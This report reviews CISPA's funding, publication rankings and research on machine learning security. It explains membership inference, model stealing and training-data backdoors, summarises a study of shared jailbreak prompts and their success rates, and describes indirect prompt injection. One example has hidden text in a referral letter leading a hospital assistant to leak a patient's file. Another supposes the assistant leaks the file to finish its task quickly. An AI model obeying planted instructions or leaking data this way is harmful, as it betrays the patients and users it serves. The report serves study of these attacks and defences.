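# CISPA's track record and influence in trustworthy machine learning research

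## What CISPA is and what its machine learning researchers study

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a German national research centre in Saarbrücken. It is legally a non-profit company owned by the Federal Republic of Germany and the state of Saarland. Its scientists study computer security, from cryptography to software that ordinary people can use safely, and many of them work on the security and privacy of machine learning.

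CISPA began in October 2011 as a competence centre for IT security at Saarland University, according to European Job Days' profile for job seekers, *CISPA*. A federal project grant funded it, and Michael Backes, a professor at the university, was its scientific director. A national centre was announced in February 2017, and on 11 September 2018 the members of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, voted to admit it (Ruffing, 2018, *Helmholtz Center for Information Security (CISPA)*). Admission had depended on a scientific evaluation that spring (Helmholtz Association, 2018). Membership began on 1 January 2019. The centre then had about 200 researchers and expected to grow to as many as 800 employees by 2026, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center*.

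In 2025 CISPA had 705 staff, including 43 faculty, the senior scientists who lead its research groups. The figures come from CISPA's annual accounts and management report, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Base funding, which the centre receives every year without applying for specific projects, was €56.3 million that year. The federal government pays 90 percent of it and Saarland pays 10 percent. Project grants added about €10.7 million, so base funding made up roughly 84 percent of grant income. The budget for 2026 is €79.0 million, including €59.2 million for staff.

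Part of the public money goes specifically to machine learning. Since 2023, a separate programme for core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI has funded research groups working where security and AI overlap. It brought in about €9.8 million in 2025, and the funders have made €7.35 million a year permanent from 2026. Companies contribute far less. CISPA's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists just over €310,000 from Apple for 2025 and an unrestricted donation of €20,000 to €30,000 from OpenAI.

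### What the base funding buys

CISPA is recruiting tenure-track faculty in trustworthy AI, with applications due on 3 January 2027. According to *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027*, a new group leader gets a five-year contract, three full-time research posts for all five years, a research budget, and a teaching load of one course per semester. CISPA evaluates the group leader in the fifth year. Those who pass get a permanent position equivalent to an endowed full professorship, and those who fail get one more year to find another position.

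Three posts for five years cost about €1.1 million at CISPA's average staff cost in 2025, which was about €75,000 per head. This estimate is rough because the average includes administrators and student assistants. By comparison, Franziska Boenisch, one of CISPA's machine learning faculty, won a European Research Council Starting Grant of about €1.5 million over five years. These grants are among the most sought-after in Europe for young scientists. A new CISPA group leader therefore starts with most of the value of a grant that a colleague elsewhere would have to compete for and would probably not win.

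University professors mostly work under different conditions. In a typical American computer science department, they pay doctoral students largely out of grants and spend a good part of the year writing proposals. At a German university, they usually teach eight or nine hours a week in term. CISPA's faculty ought to publish more than either group, and if the centre produces more papers than a university department, some of that lead is due to its funding. It is fairer to compare output per researcher, or to compare CISPA with institutes on similar terms, such as those of the Max Planck Society. CISPA's younger faculty still write grant proposals, though, because success in raising outside money is one of the centre's criteria for tenure.

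### The machine learning groups

More than 40 groups at CISPA work across six research areas. The area closest to machine learning is Trustworthy Information Processing. According to CISPA's *Research Areas*, it covers privacy guarantees, resilient machine learning and federated learning (training one model across several organisations that don't share their data). Five faculty members matter most to the centre's record in the security and privacy of machine learning.

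Mario Fritz joined CISPA in 2018 from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. He works at the intersection of information security and machine learning. His papers from 2026 include a defence against users who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, a model of the ways an attacker might get into an AI agent, and a position paper arguing that open-ended agents must be made safe before they are deployed. He also coordinates ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, an EU-funded research network. CISPA still listed him as faculty in November 2026.

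Yang Zhang and Michael Backes have worked together on attacks against language models. In 2025 they and the doctoral students Xinyue Shen and Zeyuan Chen won an award for a paper on jailbreak prompts that circulate among users. Zhang also has a project with the University of Birmingham on verifying the safety of AI systems while preserving privacy. Backes led both a research group and the centre. CISPA announced in *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* that the shareholders had temporarily released him from his operational duties as scientific director on 22 June 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported his departure in September, after the special audit of CISPA's cooperation with China had delivered its results.

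Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic jointly lead the SprintML lab. Dziedzic came to CISPA in September 2023 from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. In CISPA's *Our new Faculty*, he describes the lab's three main areas as privacy, confidentiality (in particular, preventing others from copying a model) and robustness against attacks and manipulated data. The lab is particularly interested in collaborative learning, in which several parties improve a model together and private data can leak from one to another. Boenisch's European grant funds work on protecting sensitive data in large AI models and detecting leaks from them.

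The management report that CISPA signed on 31 March 2026, before the audit, lists Zhang, Boenisch and Dziedzic as faculty. It doesn't show whether any of the three has moved since.

Some of CISPA's machine learning research has little to do with security. Sebastian Stich develops optimisation methods to reduce the energy used in training, and Rebekka Burkholz has funding from Apple to build language models for languages with little available text. Counting all of the centre's machine learning papers as trustworthiness research would therefore overstate its output in that field.

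### Attacks on a hospital's model

Trustworthy machine learning is research on making models trained on data secure, private, robust, fair and explainable. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the chest scans of 20,000 former patients. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the doctors' diagnoses. The trained model takes a new scan and returns a probability for each of several lung diseases. Other clinics can send it scans over the internet and get these probabilities back.

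Fairness would mean, for instance, that the model doesn't miss disease more often in women than in men. Explainability would let a doctor see which part of a scan led to the model's answer. In much of the work on the other three properties, researchers first attack a model and then look for a defence. Each attack needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do.

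Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. For example, an insurer with a person's scan might want to know whether that person was among the 20,000 in the hospital's training set. Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident and correct answer is evidence of membership. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's error on the record is below a threshold τ. To choose τ, the attacker trains substitute models on similar scans and compares their errors on scans that were and weren't used in training. The attacker needs only the record, some comparable data, and the ability to query the model and read its output probabilities, without seeing its parameters. The harm depends on the training set. Membership would reveal a diagnosis if the hospital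 had used only patients from its cancer ward, but little beyond the visit if it had used everyone who came for a scan.

In model stealing, the attacker might be a rival company with an ordinary customer account. It submits many scans, stores the probabilities the model returns, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It needs only scans of roughly the right kind and permission to send enough queries, not the hospital's parameters or patient records. The hospital loses the value of what it spent on training, and Dziedzic warns that close knowledge of a model also helps an attacker prepare further attacks on it. One way to detect the theft is dataset inference, which tests whether a collection of records, rather than a single record, was used in training. If the rival's model carries statistical traces of the hospital's 20,000 scans, the hospital has evidence that its model was copied.

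To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access at an earlier stage. The attacker supplies some of the training scans, or perhaps a ready-made model that the hospital then adapts. They add a small white square to the corner of a few hundred scans of diseased lungs and label them all "healthy", and the model learns to associate the square with that label. It performs as well as before on ordinary scans, so the hospital's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, but anyone who knows about the square can make the model miss a tumour by adding the square to a scan. This threat model assumes that the attacker can tamper with the training material and later alter an input, but does not need to see the finished model's parameters.

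An attacker who uses a manipulated input, or adversarial example, controls only a scan given to the model at the moment of use and has not tampered with its training. For example, the attacker might be a clinic that wants to bill for a treatment nobody needs. The clinic looks for a change δ to a scan x that changes no pixel by more than a tiny amount ε, too little for a radiologist to notice, but makes the model's answer for x + δ differ from its answer for x. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. An attacker with only a customer account can first steal a copy of the model and practise on that, since a change that fools the copy often fools the original as well.

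These assumptions are worth reading before a paper's main result. An attack that needs only a customer account threatens every model offered to the public, while one that needs the model's parameters and control over a tenth of its training data threatens few. Publication counts don't reflect this difference because each attack counts as one paper.

Two further attacks target language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give answers that its makers trained it to refuse, using only the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model treats that text as instructions. The user is then the victim. For example, instructions hidden in white text in a referral letter might lead a hospital's AI assistant to send a patient's file to a stranger.

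### Conference papers and other evidence

Computer scientists publish their important results at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish theirs in journals. They submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, a committee of other researchers reviews it, and accepted papers come out within months, whereas a journal might take more than a year. The speed suits a field in which a new model can make last year's attack obsolete. Because conferences publish the important work, hiring and tenure committees look at which ones accepted a candidate's papers, much as committees in biology look at journal titles.

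The most selective general conferences in computer security are ACM CCS (the Conference on Computer and Communications Security), IEEE S&P (the Symposium on Security and Privacy), USENIX Security and NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium). They usually reject about four in five submissions. Of the 264 conference papers that CISPA reports for 2025, only 81 appeared at these four or at the two leading cryptography conferences. Machine learning researchers also publish at their own field's conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Fritz had three papers in 2026.

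In June 2025 an international panel reviewed CISPA for the Helmholtz Association and gave it the top grade, "outstanding", in all three categories. Outsiders can't recompute that grade, but they can examine four things separately. The easiest is volume, which covers how many papers CISPA publishes at the leading conferences and how it ranks once its size is taken into account. The second is uptake, or whether other people used its results in later research or in products. The third is people and partners, which covers where its former researchers went and who chooses to work with it. The fourth is conduct, above all how the centre supervised its cooperation with institutions abroad.

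## How to count CISPA's papers at the leading security conferences

On 6 January 2021 CISPA announced that it ranked first in the world in computer security and cryptography. It cited CSRankings, a website that computer scientist Emery Berger maintains mainly for people choosing where to do a doctorate. According to *CISPA world leader in Computer Security* (Ebelshäuser, 2021), the ranking covered papers from 2011 onwards at the four security conferences and at CRYPTO and Eurocrypt, the two leading cryptography conferences.

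On its homepage in July 2026, CISPA still called itself the leading institution in computer security according to CSRankings, but gave no years. *Cutting-edge research for a secure digital future*, an undated CISPA factsheet, claims first place for security and cryptography together. An institution's rank depends on the years, region and research areas a visitor selects, so nobody can check a claim that leaves them out. The claim that did state its terms is almost six years old. Berger's *CSRankings* separates NDSS from the other three security conferences, so anyone repeating the 2021 calculation has to make sure to include it.

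### How CSRankings turns papers into a rank

CSRankings credits papers only to full-time, tenure-track faculty who can independently supervise a doctoral student in computer science, according to its *FAQ*. A paper written entirely by CISPA's doctoral students and postdocs therefore adds nothing to the centre's count.

Each paper of at least six pages at a listed conference is worth one point, which its authors split equally. An institution's adjusted count is the sum of its faculty's shares. Suppose two CISPA faculty members and three doctoral students write a paper for USENIX Security. Each author's share is 1/5, so CISPA gets 2/5. The students' 3/5 isn't credited to any institution, but if one of them later becomes a professor, the new employer gets that student's 1/5. Adding another student as sixth author would cut CISPA's credit to 2/6.

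If a visitor selects several areas, the site combines them with a geometric mean. For an adjusted count of s in security and c in cryptography, the score is √((s + 1)(c + 1)). An institution with 99 points in security and 8 in cryptography scores √(100 × 9) = 30. One with 48 and 24 scores √(49 × 25) = 35 and ranks higher, although it has 72 points in total and the first has 107. This keeps a field with many papers from dominating a smaller one. CISPA's *Conference Contributions* lists 68 papers at the four security conferences in 2025 and 13 at the two cryptography conferences. With that mix, one more cryptography paper raises CISPA's combined score roughly five times as much as one more security paper.

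CSRankings also credits all of an author's papers to their current employer, including papers they wrote elsewhere. If one of the two faculty members in the example moves to Stanford, CISPA's 2/5 falls to 1/5 and Stanford gets 1/5, even though none of the work was done there. Hiring established scientists therefore raises a centre's score as soon as the site's maintainers record the move. This helps explain how CISPA, which joined the Helmholtz Association in 2019, could lead a count that begins in 2011.

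Thorsten Holz, who studies vulnerabilities in software and computing systems, is a real example. He worked at Ruhr University Bochum from 2010 and, as CISPA (2021) announced that July, joined CISPA on 1 October 2021, so his papers can't have contributed to the January claim. He is now a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*. By the end of 2022 he had 54 papers at the four security conferences, 47 of them from Bochum and three from CISPA. These papers average about five authors each, so his share is at least ten points if a visitor selects all years. Under CSRankings' rule, those points moved from Bochum to CISPA and then to the Max Planck Society. Such moves can be delayed because the maintainers process changes of affiliation once a quarter, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms'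 *Computer Science Rankings*.

Backes's departure in September 2026 could have a larger effect. He had 82 papers at the four conferences by the end of 2022, worth at least 17 points by the same estimate. If the maintainers remove him from CISPA's list, the centre would lose that credit for every past year, even if its remaining groups publish as much as before.

### Security Circus

Davide Balzarotti, a professor at the French research institute EURECOM, started another count, Security Circus, in 2015. It covers the same four security conferences, using data he collects from their web pages. He explains on the EURECOM site that the main difference from CSRankings is how papers are credited. Crediting all of a researcher's papers to their current employer makes sense for a student deciding where to apply, he writes, but not for someone who wants to know which universities contributed most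 to the field over the years. His count credits Holz's 47 Bochum papers to Bochum.

CISPA ranks seventh in the world and first in Europe by this method, with 179 papers, according to EURECOM's *CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security*. The University of California, Berkeley, ranks first with 245. The data end in 2022, although Balzarotti says on his homepage, *Davide Balzarotti*, that the statistics are updated once a year. Bochum led Europe in the 2019 ranking, according to CASA's *HGI number 1 in Europe in the computer security ranking 2019*, but that edition also included two less selective conferences.

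CISPA's seventh place in Balzarotti's ranking is better evidence of the work done there than its first place on CSRankings, but it still slightly overstates the centre's output. Thirteen of the 179 papers appeared before CISPA was founded in October 2011, the earliest in 2006, so Balzarotti evidently counts some of Saarland University's older work as CISPA's. He also credits an institution with a whole paper even if only one of eight authors worked there.

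CISPA's researchers also rank high individually. On EURECOM's five-year author list, Backes is second in the world with 34 papers, behind XiaoFeng Wang of Indiana University with 41. Yang Zhang has 26 papers, Michael Schwarz, who works on attacks against processors, has 24, and Holz has 23. The list is undated, but it must cover 2018 to 2022, because Zhang has 27 papers on EURECOM's all-time list, which ends in 2022, and the one extra paper matches his single paper from 2017.

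These four totals add up to 107, but CISPA produced fewer papers than that. Zhang and Backes wrote 17 of theirs together, so the sum includes those twice. The list also shows authors under their latest employer, even for papers they wrote elsewhere, and only nine of Schwarz's papers and three of Holz's came from CISPA.

### The share on machine learning

None of these totals separates machine learning from the rest of computer security. CISPA's 68 papers in 2025 were split between USENIX Security (27), IEEE S&P (15), ACM CCS (15) and NDSS (11), but the centre doesn't break them down by topic. Security Circus lists titles up to 2022, so you can count the machine learning papers for the last five years it covers.

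In the table, a paper counts as CISPA's if Balzarotti names at least one CISPA author. It counts as machine learning if its title indicates that it is about attacking, protecting or examining a learned model. Papers that only use machine learning as a tool, for example to spot phishing websites, don't count as machine learning.

| Year | CISPA papers at the four security conferences | On machine learning | Share |
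| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2019 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| 2020 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 2021 | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| 2022 | 44 | 13 | 30% |

Titles are a crude guide to whether a paper is about machine learning, and a few papers could go either way. For example, a 2021 paper on hiding watermarks in text would count under a looser rule. But the trend doesn't depend on such cases. CISPA's output at these conferences grew more than fivefold in four years, and machine learning's share of it rose from zero to almost a third. At ACM CCS 2022, 7 of CISPA's 18 papers were about machine learning.

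Zhang is an author of 22 of the 23 machine learning papers in the table, including all 13 from 2022. Backes is an author of nine of those 13. Up to 2022, CISPA's machine learning papers at the security conferences therefore came almost entirely from one group and its collaborators. That may have changed since Dziedzic arrived in 2023.

If the 2022 share still held in 2025, about 20 of that year's 68 papers would be about machine learning. This is a guess, and probably low, given how much security research now concerns language models. CISPA had 40 papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2025, twice that estimate: 17 at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), 13 at ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and 10 at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In 2026 its ICLR papers rose to 20 and its ICML papers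 to 16, while its combined total at NDSS and IEEE S&P fell from 26 to 23. The centre's recent growth therefore seems to be in machine learning, though not all of that work concerns trustworthiness.

### Staff size, missing conferences and quality

CSRankings doesn't divide by the number of faculty, so an institution can rank high simply because it's large. That suits a student who wants a choice of supervisors, but it makes the ranking a poor measure of productivity. Security Circus allows a rough correction, because Balzarotti also gives the number of researchers who published from each institution. The table uses his figures for CISPA and EURECOM's figures for Bochum (from *Ruhr-University Bochum*), American universities, and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

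| Institution | Papers | Researchers | Papers per researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISPA | 179 | 102 | 1.8 |
| Ruhr University Bochum | 140 | 141 | 1.0 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 245 | 209 | 1.2 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 238 | 249 | 1.0 |
| Ohio State University | 61 | 34 | 1.8 |
| EURECOM | 65 | 37 | 1.8 |
| Tsinghua University | 101 | 145 | 0.7 |

CISPA has 1.8 papers per researcher. None of the six institutions with more papers exceeds 1.3, and the institutions that match CISPA's rate are much smaller, so size alone doesn't explain its position.

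However, the table's researcher counts cover everyone who ever appeared as an author from that institution, including students, so they are not staff numbers. A few very productive people can also greatly raise the number of papers per researcher. Backes is an author of 78 of CISPA's 179 papers. Without him and those papers, the centre has 101 papers for 101 researchers, or about 1.0 each. Removing Holz from Bochum in the same way leaves about 0.7, so CISPA still leads its closest German rival, but it no longer stands out from Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, whose top authors are still included. This measure also doesn't remove the advantage of CISPA's base funding.

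For this field, the missing conferences are a more serious problem. CSRankings counts NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR under machine learning, so a ranking for security leaves them out. In 2025 that would have excluded 40 of the 108 papers CISPA published across the four security conferences and these three. The separation has a good reason, because if the security ranking included every machine learning paper, a university with a big machine learning department could climb it without doing any security research.

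Selecting both areas on the site combines all security papers, including those on web browsers and Bluetooth, with all machine learning papers, including those on faster training. The site has no category for the overlap, so the result doesn't measure trustworthy machine learning. A fair ranking would require checking the papers from both groups of conferences and applying the same topic rule to every institution. CISPA's first place in security is not a substitute for such a ranking, since most of the papers counted toward it in the years with available titles had nothing to do with machine learning.

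CSRankings also measures only quantity. Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a critical blog post, points out that a paper outside the designated conferences gets no points. Even a paper in *Nature* or *Science* gets none, because Berger takes his data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography that doesn't index them. Within the designated conferences, a paper whose attack forces companies to change their products gets the same credit as one whose attack nobody ever uses again.

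Berger's defence is that selective conferences already filter papers for quality to some extent. He argues in the FAQ that their papers get many more citations on average than papers elsewhere, and that citation counts are easier to manipulate, for instance because some universities tell their faculty to cite each other. This is a fair reply up to a point. The four security conferences are selective enough that 68 accepted papers in a year are good evidence that CISPA does a large amount of competent work. But an average for a whole conference doesn't show whether a particular centre's papers are among its best or its most forgettable. The rules also split credit among authors, which removes the gain from adding names, but a group can still double its points for one result by dividing it into two six-page papers, if both are accepted.

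## Which results others took up, and how they relate to AI safety

Citations are the simplest sign that researchers used a result. *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, a ranking hosted by TU Berlin, compares each paper's citations with the average for security papers of the same year. *Do Anything Now* (2023), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, ranks first. It is a study of jailbreak prompts by four CISPA researchers and one from the company NetApp. It had 699 citations in July 2025, about 91 times the average for 2024. The ranking still used that count in October 2026.

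Timing partly explains the size of the lead. The team posted the paper in August 2023, but the ranking dates it to 2024, when it appeared at ACM CCS. It therefore had nearly two years to collect citations, probably longer than most other 2024 papers. The positions of recent papers are also unstable. In an autumn 2024 copy of the ranking, another paper by Shen, Backes and Zhang, on stealing the prompts behind AI-generated images, was 24th with just 18 citations. By July 2025 it had dropped out of the top 100.

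### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) carried out the first membership inference attack on machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker first had to train several substitute models with the same structure as the target, usually on data from the same distribution.

In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues, five of the six from CISPA, dropped these requirements one at a time. Their first attacker trains one substitute model instead of ten. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, 95 percent of the records it labelled as members were members, and it found 95 percent of all members. The older attack did no better. The second attacker has no similar data and trains the substitute on newsgroup posts, but the same two figures against the photograph model are still 94 and 93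 percent. This is possible because the attack uses only the model's three highest probabilities, in descending order, and ignores which categories they belong to. The third attacker trains no model and applies a threshold to a statistic such as the highest probability.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the CIFAR-100 model classified only 22 percent of new photographs correctly, which suggests it had largely memorised its training set. Salem and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off connections during training to reduce memorisation. Both of the first attacker's figures fell to about 60 percent, while the model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

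Half of the records in these tests were members, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticised studies that left out the false-alarm rate, since most records are non-members. The first attacker's figures imply that it wrongly flags about 5 percent of non-members. Suppose someone runs the attack on the two million residents of a region to find the 20,000 whose scans a hospital used for training. It flags 19,000 of those patients and 99,000 other people, so only 16 percent of the people it flags were in the training data.

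In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed a stricter measure: how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for example no more than one in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly on it. Their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful at such low false-positive rates, but it needs tens or hundreds of reference models. The strongest attacks came to need more preparation, whereas ML-Leaks had reduced it.

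ML-Leaks showed that the threat was broader than Shokri and colleagues had assumed, but later researchers build more directly on other papers. Recent work on language models usually credits the attack that needs the least computation, a threshold on the model's error, to a different 2018 paper by Samuel Yeom and colleagues. ML-Leaks is also missing from the top 100 in the citation ranking, for which a 2019 paper needed about 1,300 citations. Shokri and colleagues' paper had 6,097 in July 2025.

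Membership inference is harder on language models because developers often train them in a single pass over trillions of words, so each passage has little effect on the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that attacks barely beat random guessing.

Some earlier successes had another cause. One popular benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members, so an attack could score well by detecting when an article was written. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the old articles with others from the same period that the model had not trained on. The attack still labelled these as members, with an AUC of 0.7. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

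### From single records to whole datasets

Maini and colleagues replied with a version of dataset inference for language models. Maini had already used the method in *Dataset Inference* (2021) to identify stolen classifiers. Dziedzic is the only CISPA researcher among the 2024 paper's four authors. The others worked in the United States and Canada.

Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on her books. She gives a neutral arbiter passages from the published books and comparable passages from unpublished drafts. The arbiter then proceeds as follows:

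1. Split both sets of passages into two halves.
2. Run 52 existing membership tests on the first half, and fit a linear model that weights them according to how well they separate published from unpublished passages.
3. Use those weights to give each passage in the second half a single score.
4. Apply a t-test, a standard statistical test for a difference between two averages, to the scores of the published and unpublished passages.

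If the model never trained on the books, the two averages should be about equal.

Averaging makes a weak signal useful. If the two averages differ by δ standard deviations and each group has n passages, the test statistic is roughly δ√(n/2). With δ = 0.1, comparing one published passage with one unpublished passage gives the right answer only 53 percent of the time. With 1,000 passages in each group, the statistic is about 2.2, which chance alone would reach or exceed about once in 80 tries.

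Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. It detected training on all 20 parts of the dataset, with p-values below 0.1. It needed at most 1,000 passages, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts. It gave no false positives when both groups of passages were new to the model. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, but the researchers repeated each test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). The result is at least as large as the largest of the ten p-values, so it can fall below 0.1 only if all ten do.

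The main weakness is the comparison text. In the experiment, the unseen passages came from the same distribution as the training data, but a novelist's rejected drafts may differ from her finished chapters in ways that have nothing to do with training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, add that publication itself changes what is on the internet. A model that never trained on the book may have trained on reviews that quote it, and would then predict the published passages better than the drafts. Nobody outside the company can check by retraining the model without the book, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) had already reported that the original classifier version produced false accusations against models trained independently on similar data.

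Zhang and colleagues prefer that owners prepare their data in advance. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model later ranks the true number among the k most likely out of N possible numbers, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N. This guarantee is sound, but the method doesn't help someone who has already published a book without such a marker.

Other groups have developed dataset inference further. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to single documents and collections of documents. Maini and colleagues' test needs error values that companies often hide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) and *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) offer versions that work without them. In the second, the tester trains the suspect model further on part of the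 dataset and measures how much its outputs change. They change more if the model had already trained on that data.

Newer evidence supports the move to collections. Boenisch and Dziedzic took part in a study led by Google DeepMind, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The team trained more than 4,000 reference models, which few attackers could do, and LiRA still stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical training conditions. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six less compute-intensive attacks on Pythia models with carefully matched data, and none was significantly better than chance.

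Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually clean experiment in October. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, after inserting one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin toss. For comparison, they used the developer's own run, which had the same data apart from these substitutions. Even with this ideal comparison, the main attack identified only 3.8 percent of documents inserted once, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection of documents 80 percent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With only an earlier public version of the model for comparison, the test needed 87 pairs.

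The same experiment supports the concern about comparison text. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain inserted papers had over their held-out partners. Dziedzic and his co-authors were therefore right that collections can reveal what single records can't, but a court would still need well-matched text and, ideally, a close copy of the model that hadn't trained on the disputed works.

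### Jailbreak prompts

Shen and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts that ordinary people share. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them. These came from 803 accounts, most of which posted only one, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. From September 2023, websites overtook Reddit and Discord and supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks.

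The team then tested six language models on questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech and malware. The five most effective jailbreak prompts worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95 percent of the time, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. An open model called Dolly answered 86 percent of the forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts worked less than 10 percent of the time, but small changes in wording restored much of the effect of the best ones. Three external filters reduced success rates by at most nine percentage points.

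These success rates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023. The real prompts and test questions that the team made public have remained useful for longer, and they probably explain many of the citations. The subject probably helped too, since the third-ranked paper, published in 2024 and cited 397 times, is also about jailbreaks. There is less evidence that the work affected companies. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS, an academic group, had acknowledged them by the time they submitted the paper. This evidence doesn't show that their report led to OpenAI's November update.

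### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when companies were starting to connect language models to search engines, email and other software. They compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code, because a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. The possible harms included data theft, fraud and messages that spread from one user's assistant to another's. This showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

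CISPA deserves about half of the credit. Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz worked there, while the other three authors came from Saarland University and the company sequire technology. Abdelnabi shared lead authorship equally with Kai Greshake, who was not at CISPA. The paper credits Perez and colleagues with showing earlier that users could override an application's instructions. The new idea was that a third party could do so remotely.

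Indirect prompt injection is now a standard concept and term in the industry. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language model applications and distinguishes direct from indirect forms. The US standards agency NIST covers indirect prompt injection separately in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In its January 2025 safety document for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI treats prompt injection as one of the product's main risks.

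This line of work has the clearest practical influence of the three, but it does not count toward CISPA's position on CSRankings or Security Circus because the paper appeared at a workshop.

### Security research and AI safety

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Alignment research is the part that deals with models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The security papers described above all assume a human opponent, whether a curious outsider, a company that trained on someone's book, a user asking a forbidden question or a stranger who plants text on a web page.

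In the earlier example, the hospital's AI assistant might send out a patient's file because a stranger planted the instruction in a referral letter. The hospital would then need a way to stop the assistant from obeying instructions in the text it reads. That defence is useless if the assistant instead sent the file because that was the quickest way to finish its task. Researchers would then have to find out what the model had learned to pursue in training, and how to change it. But a separate program that blocks patient files from leaving the hospital's network would help in both cases, because it doesn't depend on why the assistant sent the file.

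Trustworthy machine learning and AI safety overlap most on agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Greshake and colleagues noticed that an attacker might only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. The ability to work out those steps also makes an agent with unintended aims more dangerous. The two fields also overlap on misuse, since jailbreaks test whether a model's safety training holds up against a determined user. But a low jailbreak success rate is weak evidence of how a model would behave when nobody is attacking it.

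CISPA's work on agents is closer to alignment research, though it doesn't quite qualify as such. Fritz's 2026 position paper on open-ended agents raises a concern that doesn't require an attacker, but his papers that year on attacks against chatbots and agents deal with the usual human attacker.

Fritz also coordinates ELSIS, the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems. It builds on ELSA, the EU-funded network he leads, but is funded by Germany's federal research ministry. A CISPA job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems*, describes research on robustness and security, privacy and decentralised AI, and human oversight and governance. The network has more than 40 associated institutions and companies, and will also maintain 14 public benchmarks in areas from autonomous driving to language models.

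A second advertisement, CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy (m/f/d)*, adds forecasts of AI capabilities and threats, at least four policy papers, and regular contact with the EU AI Office and the German AI Safety Institute. These plans, if carried out, would give CISPA a direct route to regulators. Of the topics in the two advertisements, human oversight is the closest to alignment, but neither mentions models with unintended aims.

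CISPA's current call for faculty lists the security, privacy and safety of AI models and autonomous agents as its first field. CISPA is also seeking specialists in interpretability, which studies how models arrive at their outputs and is useful in both trustworthy machine learning and AI safety. The call doesn't name alignment, but it is open to other suitable topics.

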